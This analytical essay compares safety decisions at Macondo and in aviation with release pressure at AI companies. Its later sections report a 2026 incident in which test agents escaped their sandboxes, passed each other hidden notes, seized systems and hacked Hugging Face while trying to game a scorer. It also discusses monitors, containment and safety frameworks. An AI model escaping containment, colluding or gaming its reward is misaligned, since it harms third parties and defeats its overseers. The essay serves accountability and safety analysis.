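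*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, lists nine decisions that increased the risk when a less risky choice was available. Most of them also saved time. The commission, which President Obama set up after the spill, found no sign that any of the nine had gone through a comprehensive risk analysis, a peer review or a formal review of changes. The last column of the table below shows what lesser checks took place. The riser is the pipe between the rig and the seabed, and the spacer is a fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart.

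| Decision | Safer choice | Effect on time | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use six centralizers, which keep the well's steel pipe in the middle of the hole | Wait for more of the preferred type | Saved time | A computer model called for more than six |
| Pump the cement without waiting for the last stability test | Wait, or redesign the mix | Saved time | Earlier tests showed that the mix was unstable |
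| Send home the team that was to evaluate the cement | Run the evaluation | Saved time | A decision tree that relied mainly on whether fluid had leaked into the rock |
| Make the spacer from leftover materials | Use a proven spacer | Saved time | No thorough test for this purpose |
| Remove mud from the riser before setting the upper cement plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | None found |
| Set that plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Set it higher up, or in mud | Unclear | The regulator approved it in under 90 minutes |
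| Leave without adding another physical barrier | Add a mechanical plug | Saved time | None found |
| Stop investigating a troubling pressure test | Run more checks | Saved time | A discussion on the rig |
| Bypass the monitored mud pits and do several jobs at once | Keep fluid flowing through the pits | Saved time | None found |

People on shore made the first seven decisions, and people on the rig made the last two.

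The dispute over centralizers shows how such a decision could happen. Centralizers keep the pipe in the middle of the well. If it sits off-centre, cement flows unevenly around it and can leave channels for gas. BP's original designs called for at least sixteen centralizers, but its supplier had only six of the preferred type in stock. When an engineer at Halliburton, the cement contractor, calculated that six were too few, a BP team leader had fifteen more flown out by helicopter. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, objected that they were the wrong kind, that parts could come loose in the well and that fitting them would take ten hours. BP used the six. One BP engineer disagreed with a colleague's case for using fewer, but ended his email, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine."

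BP later said that the fifteen additional centralizers may have been the right kind after all. The Commission could not establish that leaving them out directly caused the blowout.

Halliburton's laboratory had meanwhile tested the cement mix, which contained nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter. Two tests in February and one in April indicated that the mix was unstable. The laboratory then doubled the preparation time and ran the test again, with an arguably better result. The Commission found no disciplined technical analysis behind the change, and Halliburton may have pumped the cement before the new result was ready.

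### How the crew explained away the pressure test

After the evaluation team left, the only remaining check on the cement was the negative pressure test. In this test, the crew releases the pressure inside the well to imitate conditions once the mud is removed, then closes the well and watches the gauge. The pressure stays at zero if the cement is holding and rises if something is leaking in.

The crew began at 5 p.m. On the first attempt they couldn't get the pressure in the drill pipe below 266 pounds per square inch (psi), and when they closed the pipe it jumped to 1,262. They noticed fluid leaking past a seal in the blowout preventer and tightened the seal. On the second attempt the pressure fell to zero but climbed to at least 773 psi. On the third it fell to zero again and rose to 1,400. A group of BP and Transocean executives, who were visiting partly to mark the rig's injury record,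 passed through while the crew was puzzling over the readings.

According to BP's staff, Jason Anderson, a senior Transocean crewman, attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pressed on the rubber seal, which in turn pressed on the fluid below. A BP trainee couldn't recall anyone agreeing or disagreeing with him. Anderson died that night, so his account of the conversation is missing.

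Don Vidrine, one of BP's two supervisors on the rig, then insisted on repeating the test through the kill line, a separate narrow pipe. The kill line showed no flow or pressure for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. Both pipes led into the same well, so the readings should have matched. At 8 p.m. the crew and supervisors accepted the reassuring kill line reading and moved on. The Commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have caused the 1,400 psi reading, and that the untested spacer may have blocked the kill line.

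Repeating the test was reasonable, but the crew should have explained the two conflicting readings before removing any more mud. They had no written procedure for interpreting the test, and neither BP nor Transocean had formally trained them to do it. They also knew little about how difficult the cement job had been. A genuine failure could have meant many days of repairs. The Commission thought the crew had started by assuming that the well could not be flowing, then kept testing and looking for explanations until they had convinced themselves.

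The Commission believed that nobody on the rig had consulted the engineers on shore, but a later federal investigation found that Vidrine had mentioned the readings to a BP engineer in Houston by phone, nearly an hour after the crew had moved on. The engineer replied that the two readings could not both be right if the crew had set the test up properly. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and the work continued. So a second opinion may not help much if it comes after the decision and the person giving it can't or won't insist on stopping.

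Four months earlier, another Transocean crew in the North Sea had passed a similar test. Gas then entered the well as they replaced mud with seawater, but they closed it in time. Transocean lost 11.2 days and more than £5 million to the near miss, and warned in a presentation that "tested barriers can fail." By Transocean's account, neither the presentation nor a later advisory reached the Deepwater Horizon.

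From about 9 p.m., the pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have been falling. At 9:30 the driller noticed that the drill pipe and kill line pressures differed and stopped the pumps to investigate, but did not close the well. Mud burst onto the rig floor about ten minutes later, and the first explosion came at 9:49. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* describes failures of the cement, the pressure test, the well monitoring, and the blowout preventer, in that order.

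### Trading safety for time, or misreading the danger

Some evidence suggests that people at Macondo consciously weighed the time and expense of safer choices. Guide included the ten hours among his objections to the extra centralizers. BP made its spacer from leftover materials to avoid disposing of them on shore as hazardous waste. William Reilly, co-chair of the Commission, said in KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame For BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011) that the pattern of errors had made the commissioners see a large problem.

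But people can know that a choice saves time without recognizing that it is dangerous. BP's engineers were preoccupied with a different danger, that too much pressure would fracture the rock at the bottom of the well. They therefore pumped the cement slowly, used little of it, and first circulated only about 350 of the 2,760 barrels of mud needed for a full cleaning. These choices weakened the cement job, but the engineers made them to avoid an accident they had nearly had on April 9, when the rock cracked and mud leaked away. BP recognized the danger that time and gave up something valuable for safety by stopping drilling 1,840 feet short of its target.

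The people on the rig were also risking their own lives, so it is hard to believe that they knew the well was leaking and carried on. This argument is weaker for the people on shore, who made most of the nine decisions.

The Commission could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it would cost less, and it accepted that no one would ever know what had motivated the people who died. Commissioners went further when they said they did not believe individual workers had consciously put profit first. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) objected that it was unclear how they could have concluded this when so many of BP's decisions saved time and money. The objection is fair, since a lack of proof that workers consciously put profit first doesn't show that they didn't.

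The pattern can't establish motive either. The Commission chose the nine decisions as examples of ones that raised risk while potentially saving time, so their number doesn't show how often the team took the slower option. The team sometimes did, as when it flew out the extra centralizers and when Vidrine repeated the pressure test. The most likely explanation, at least for the decisions on shore, is that the engineers knew roughly how many hours each choice would save but had never worked out how much risk it added, which made the risk easy to treat as small.

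The Commission recommended a rule that would work whatever people's motives. Companies should have to show that a cheaper or faster procedure is equally safe before using it, and if there is no time for the analysis, they should use only proven procedures. Under this rule, the engineers could still have used six centralizers, but only after someone had shown that doing so was equally safe.

In its defence, the industry argued that Macondo was an exception. Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, told KUNC that companies had drilled more than 42,000 wells in the Gulf over 65 years. That record suggests that the average risk per well was low, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of drilling a deep well in fragile, unfamiliar rock. The near miss in the North Sea also suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one crew.

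### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority is a worker's or manager's formal right to halt an operation they think is unsafe. It helps only if someone recognizes the danger and is willing to bear the consequences of being wrong. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon had this authority, but it did not help on April 20 because the people watching the gauges had persuaded themselves that the well was sound. On Claymore, the danger was visible from the deck, but the manager did not use his authority for about an hour.

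In March 2010, weeks before the blowout, consultants working for Transocean surveyed and interviewed hundreds of its employees, including the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. According to the National Commission's chapter on safety culture, about 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The question was about other people's fears, so the result doesn't show how many workers would have kept quiet themselves. The consultants also rated the rig as relatively strong in many aspects of safety management.

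Other surveys have asked people what they did. The RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed more than 2,500 employees in about 2010, and they said they stepped in on only about 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They often held back because they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The figure is only a rough guide, because the consultancy sells training in how to intervene and people probably overstate how often they speak up. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about times when they had thought it necessary to speak up about safety. The crew members had stayed silent roughly half the time, for reasons that included fear of punishment and of damaging relationships with colleagues.

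Rank also seems to matter. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's mistakes played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. A likely reason is that captains readily correct a first officer's mistakes, while first officers hesitate to challenge a captain. Captains may also take over in difficult conditions, which would explain some of the pattern.

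In a 2013 House of Commons debate, one speaker accepted that top managers sincerely put safety first (Parallel Parliament, *Piper Alpha Disaster Debate*, 2013). He thought the difficulty lay further down, where reporting a problem gets in the way of people's job of producing oil and gas. Decades after his inquiry, Cullen similarly said he feared that offshore workers still worried about raising safety concerns (BBC, *Piper Alpha judge worries that workers still fear raising concerns*).

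### Why pilots press on

Aviation researchers have studied momentum pressure more closely than anyone else, because pilots often have to decide whether to continue a planned flight as conditions worsen. The NASA psychologist Judith Orasanu and her colleagues examined the same 37 accidents and found that in about three-quarters of the crews' tactical decision errors, the crew kept to the original plan despite signs that they should change it.

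Accident reports can't show how often pilots press on and land safely. Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak (1999), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared flight paths with weather radar around Dallas–Fort Worth airport. Pilots flew through the storm in about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters. They were more likely to do so near the airport, when they were more than fifteen minutes late, and when following another aircraft. Momentum pressure should be strongest in these conditions, though pilots close to a runway also have less room to turn away.

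Douglas Wiegmann, Juliann Goh and David O'Hare (2002) used a flight simulator to test whether pilots continue into bad weather because they have already invested in the journey. Pilots who met the weather early in the flight flew further into it than those who met it late, the opposite of what would be expected if investment were the main cause. They were also more optimistic about the conditions. More experienced pilots turned back sooner. The researchers concluded that misjudging the situation explained at least part of the behaviour. Pilots in a simulator face no real danger or angry passengers, so the experiment may understate the effect of commitment to a journey, but it supports the view that people at Macondo could have kept going without deciding that time mattered more than safety.

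Like engineers with an error budget, airlines set limits for landings beforehand. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned at a set height, the crew is supposed to climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots climb away in only about 3% of the approaches that break these limits. Most of the other approaches still end in a safe landing, which probably leads pilots to think the limits are too strict.

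Frontier safety frameworks also depend on conditions that a company sets in advance, and AI companies have sometimes withheld models. But pilots usually continue even after breaching limits that are clearer than most AI thresholds. An AI company has weeks to decide, while a pilot has seconds, so its staff can investigate a bad result properly and consult outsiders. They can also use that time to rerun the test and find a reason to prefer the second result.

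## Release deadlines and safety testing in AI companies

An AI company can spend weeks investigating a bad test result only if its launch date leaves enough time. Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies have that time, because no public inquiry has reconstructed an AI release decision the way investigators reconstructed the decisions at Piper Alpha and Macondo. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts, a few former employees, and people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

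Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. An email written at the time shows what someone knew and when. A named witness risks their reputation, and others can ask how close they were to the decision. An unnamed source may be just as truthful, but readers can't judge whether the person was in a position to know or held a grudge. Even proof that testing was rushed doesn't show that the rush changed the decision, since the company might have released the same model on the same day after a longer test.

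### Sources of pressure in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replace their leading models every few months, so a rival may overtake a delayed model before any customer uses it. Models that anyone can download add to the pressure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. By that measure, a three-month delay would eliminate the closed models' lead.

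Money is a second source of pressure. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that the company had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in nearly $1 billion a week. If a late model reduced sales by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $48 million, not counting later sales lost from customers who never came back.

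AI companies also commit to paying for computing power years before they know how much revenue their models will bring in. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had since given investors a lower spending target of about $600 billion by 2030. Commitments on this scale create momentum pressure as well as production pressure, because payments come due even if the next model isn't ready.

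OpenAI and Anthropic both spent 2026 planning to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had done so by late November. A listed company has to explain a missed launch to shareholders, and its share price may fall the same day. But it must also disclose serious risks, so a listing can make a known safety problem harder to ignore.

Rivalry between states also pushes American companies both to move faster, to stay ahead of China, and to tighten security, to stop foreign governments stealing their technology. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the conflict between speed and security inside OpenAI. Five unnamed people said that staff had warned top executives and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google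 and Anthropic than about security.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made a similar claim under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and had recently shown that its programme works. DePue's statement is evidence of how an insider saw the incentives, but he was writing about AI leaders in general and about protecting secrets. Neither he nor the unnamed staff described a safety test being cut short.

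One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If that is right, the company could spare the engineers once it saw the need. This fits Woods's observation that safety departments gain influence after an accident. It also suggests that executives had a choice despite competition.

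### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post published *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), by Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski. Three unnamed people told the reporters that safety staff had felt pressured to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet the launch date. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

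OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its testing team, also unnamed, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the schedule had been squeezed. Both sides therefore agreed that the schedule was short, which makes that part of the story fairly reliable.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o missed a safety problem. Deepa Seetharaman, citing unnamed sources, reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) that a later analysis had found the model too persuasive for OpenAI's internal standards. The system card that OpenAI published in August 2024 rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, which the company's rules allowed. Pressure shortened the testing, but no public document shows that a longer test would have stopped the launch.

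In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, down from months. She relied mainly on eight people familiar with the process, who attributed the change to competition. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If so, a test lasting a few days could have missed them.

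Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied on the record that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. That could explain part of the change, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. The explanation is less convincing for elicitation, where specialists have to work out why a model failed and try another approach.

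A document published by METR, which examined OpenAI's o3 model that April, supports the testers on this point. METR had access to o3 for about three weeks before the launch. It warned that it had done the work in a relatively short time and that more effort might have revealed greater abilities, though it didn't claim that OpenAI should have held o3 back.

Companies also published safety documentation late or not at all. GPT-4o's system card came out almost three months after the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining the delay by saying the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. These dates are weak evidence of rushed testing, because staff may have finished the tests and fallen behind only on the writing.

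On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry or had bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that could have confirmed their doubts. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

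In this case, a company document shows that executives heard a warning and overrode it. None of the reports about GPT-4o's original launch show this. But OpenAI's explanation involved no deadline, and if there was any pressure, it came from the model's popularity with users. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that people who tried this version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. That measured gain outweighed the staff's vague unease. OpenAI said that in future it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgment.

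### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests needed to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the Times that OpenAI added no safeguards in response.

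If this account is right, it is the most direct evidence yet that a launch date affected a safety decision at an AI company, but some parts of it are better supported than others. The reporters saw the employees' emails, which document the warning. The executives' reply matters most here, but the reporters don't explain how they learned of it. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees, whom the paper didn't name.

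In *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) recounted the Times story at length and included OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He conceded that it needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some of its development. In this account, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the executives.

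The two employees said colleagues had been raising similar concerns for months, and that OpenAI either ignored the concerns or acted on them too slowly. In messages seen by the Times, staff also asked whether the software the company used to manage its daily security work had flaws. Employees said Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, were responsible for many everyday security decisions.

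Outsiders met some of the same resistance. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. In a reply that the Times saw, Stuckey made a disparaging remark about the lengths they had gone to. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. The well-documented episode shows a senior manager reacting badly to bad news, but it had no apparent connection to a launch date.

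Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, blamed the models' behaviour on poor security and careless training, and said other AI companies weren't much better. He left OpenAI in 2024, so he can't have seen the 2026 decisions from the inside.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The models in the July attack were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction. OpenAI was testing whether they could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no internet access.

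They had been getting around these restrictions for weeks. The table below follows the account in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving each other notes in a shared store of software | No known response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team noticed the notes and some of the internet access |
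| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store | Investigated an alarm and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline and found the intrusion |
| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | Restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alarm, stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face |

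The agents got into Hugging Face using passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in the platform's software. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied some private code. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

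The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected that it might check whether they had solved the tasks honestly, but OpenAI had never built that check.

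OpenAI's own figures support the point about impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that a training run behind the main model had increasingly rewarded cheating. A more careful review of the test and the training might therefore have removed part of the cause, in addition to whatever better monitoring could have caught.

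Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any other important redactions. They also admitted that, while drafting, they were aware that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Their evidence about the agents is still strong because they read many of the messages and the agents' recorded reasoning. They offer no evidence about the managers, because OpenAI's investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training were outside their remit.

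### Did the launch date make the difference?

The best argument that pressure to move quickly contributed to the attack is that OpenAI left the tests that led to it without monitoring it already used elsewhere. Its automatic monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding work with AI. Employees had warned about poor monitoring during tests, and executives had reportedly answered that the tests must move quickly. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

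Each step in this argument has a gap. The Times described the emails as concerning OpenAI's newest models in general, and it isn't clear that they covered these tests. OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors, so the version available in the spring might have missed the signs. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A launch date for another model could still have hurried the staff who ran both, but that claim would need evidence.

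The decisions in the table are similarly hard to explain. On June 27, responders traced the alarm to agents that were using the software store as a message board and as a way into the network. They understood much of what was happening but still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's report gives no reason. The responders may have been protecting a schedule, or may have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability. The second explanation is normalization of deviance, which can occur without a deadline.

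The restart on July 7 came two days after staff found that agents controlled the software store. That speed looks like production pressure, but staff had blocked the route they knew about, removed the exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which would have seemed a reasonable repair to anyone who thought the problem was a single software flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. One team had seen the communication in May, and the responders had identified it in June.

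That looks like structural secrecy, much as when the Deepwater Horizon crew never received Transocean's lessons from the North Sea. Better reporting might have prevented the restart even under a tight schedule. If the leaders had known about the message board and restarted anyway, production pressure would be a much stronger explanation.

OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. Its technical report concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the shorter summary said they "should" have. OpenAI expected lawsuits, so it was probably careful in both documents about anything that might imply it deliberately traded safety for speed. Its admissions against its own interest, such as the missing monitors and the June 27 advice, deserve more trust than its silence about deadlines.

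OpenAI's new rules are at least designed to make stopping easier. When the most severe alarm goes off, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, responders on June 27 would have had to show that the agents were harmless to keep the test running. Instead, the test continued because nobody had shown that the agents were dangerous. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers had shifted the burden of proof the other way, onto those who wanted to stop. OpenAI's rule applies to tests and research, where a pause is less disruptive than a missed launch, and 30 minutes is long enough for responders to find a comforting explanation. OpenAI also paused some of its training and later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

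### Lawsuits and investigations

State officials began asking for documents within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve internal records. California served its own subpoena at the end of September and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state blames the company's internal culture. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in a newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News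 International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. The state and OpenAI disagree partly about facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI's own alarm three days later led its staff to the connection.

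The state also objects that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing. OpenAI can fairly answer that a test with every safeguard switched on can't show what a model would do if someone got past them. But removing safeguards makes strong containment more important, because the sandbox then has to prevent the harm the safeguards would have prevented.

OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that it had been singled out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Pusateri as saying that the company had made an extensive and open effort to understand what went wrong. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. These disclosures suggest that the cause was partly a shared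 method of testing, though companies under the same competitive pressure could also share the same bad habits.

The complaint casts doubt on how open the effort was. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or still under review. If the figures are right, though, anyone judging the company's record from public reports would have seen only about a third of the incidents.

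The suit could also produce the missing evidence on production pressure. If it goes ahead, lawyers can demand the executives' reply to the two employees, the launch schedule for that month, and the notes of whoever decided to restart the tests on July 7. Any of these could show whether the launch date influenced the decision, which no newspaper report has shown.

The penalties are harder to judge as a deterrent. California is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. The total could be far larger if the court counted the people misled instead. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and either could cost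 OpenAI much more than the penalties.

Four nonprofit groups have brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Suing all five companies answers the objection that one is being singled out, and a court order binding all of them would weaken the argument that a careful company only loses ground to its rivals.

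The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit alleging that the company released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings. This allegation is closer to a claim about a release decision than anything in the Hugging Face cases. However, the announcement comes from one side's lawyers and is not evidence that the warnings existed or that anyone suppressed them.

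The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. Both companies have disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the law does apply, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion on revenue of $50 billion. If it doesn't, Europe's rules would cover the decision to release a model but not the testing stage, when these hacks occurred.

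### What employees feared in November

By late November, the worry inside the companies had moved to models they hadn't yet released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

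Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the matter told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several at frontier companies felt their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

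Two dozen people is a lot for a story of this kind, so a few disgruntled employees are unlikely to have invented the concern. However, all of them were unnamed, and some worked outside the companies. Their fear was also about future decisions. By their own account, both companies had so far kept these models back because they couldn't make them safe enough, rather than giving way to a deadline.

Some of Mills's sources described a proposal to stop releasing the best models and keep them for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company would have no launch date to meet, but its staff would have a more powerful tool than any competitor could buy and a strong incentive to use it quickly.

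## When AI companies reach their own safety thresholds: rules revised and releases withheld

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reached thresholds in their own frontier safety frameworks. By then, both had given themselves more freedom to proceed if a rival did, but both then stopped some of their work.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has two sets of safeguards for each dangerous capability. Anthropic plans to implement one set whatever its rivals do. The other is more demanding and describes what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each have a single set of requirements but allow exceptions.

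| Company | When a model meets a threshold | When a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Carries out its own list, but "cannot commit" to following the industry list alone | Has no duty to delay, but would "strongly consider pausing" |
| OpenAI | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release and, at the Critical level, during development | "May adjust" its requirements, under four conditions |
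| Google DeepMind | Releases the model widely only after an internal body accepts the safety case | Following the framework "may depend" on whether others adopt similar protocols |

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. It makes no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue would be strongest. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, its directors must approve the risk assessment.

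In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is making the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. For example, a criminal whom ChatGPT refuses to help could use the rival's model.

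Stelling and colleagues object that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. Two companies that both kept to OpenAI's conditions couldn't weaken each other's standards, because neither could drop below the other. But a single careless company could allow all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. Measuring risk relative to competitors also makes much more sense for misuse than for accidents. If OpenAI's own agents escape from a test, their victims are harmed just as much even if another company contains its agents less well.

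Google DeepMind's clause is the broadest of the three because it has no conditions like OpenAI's. The company justifies the clause by arguing that some safeguards do little for society unless every leading developer adopts them.

### Anthropic's February revision

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. One of the three reasons it gave for dropping this commitment was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The results of a longer laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

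Another reason was that governments had done little about AI safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness. Anthropic also thought no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

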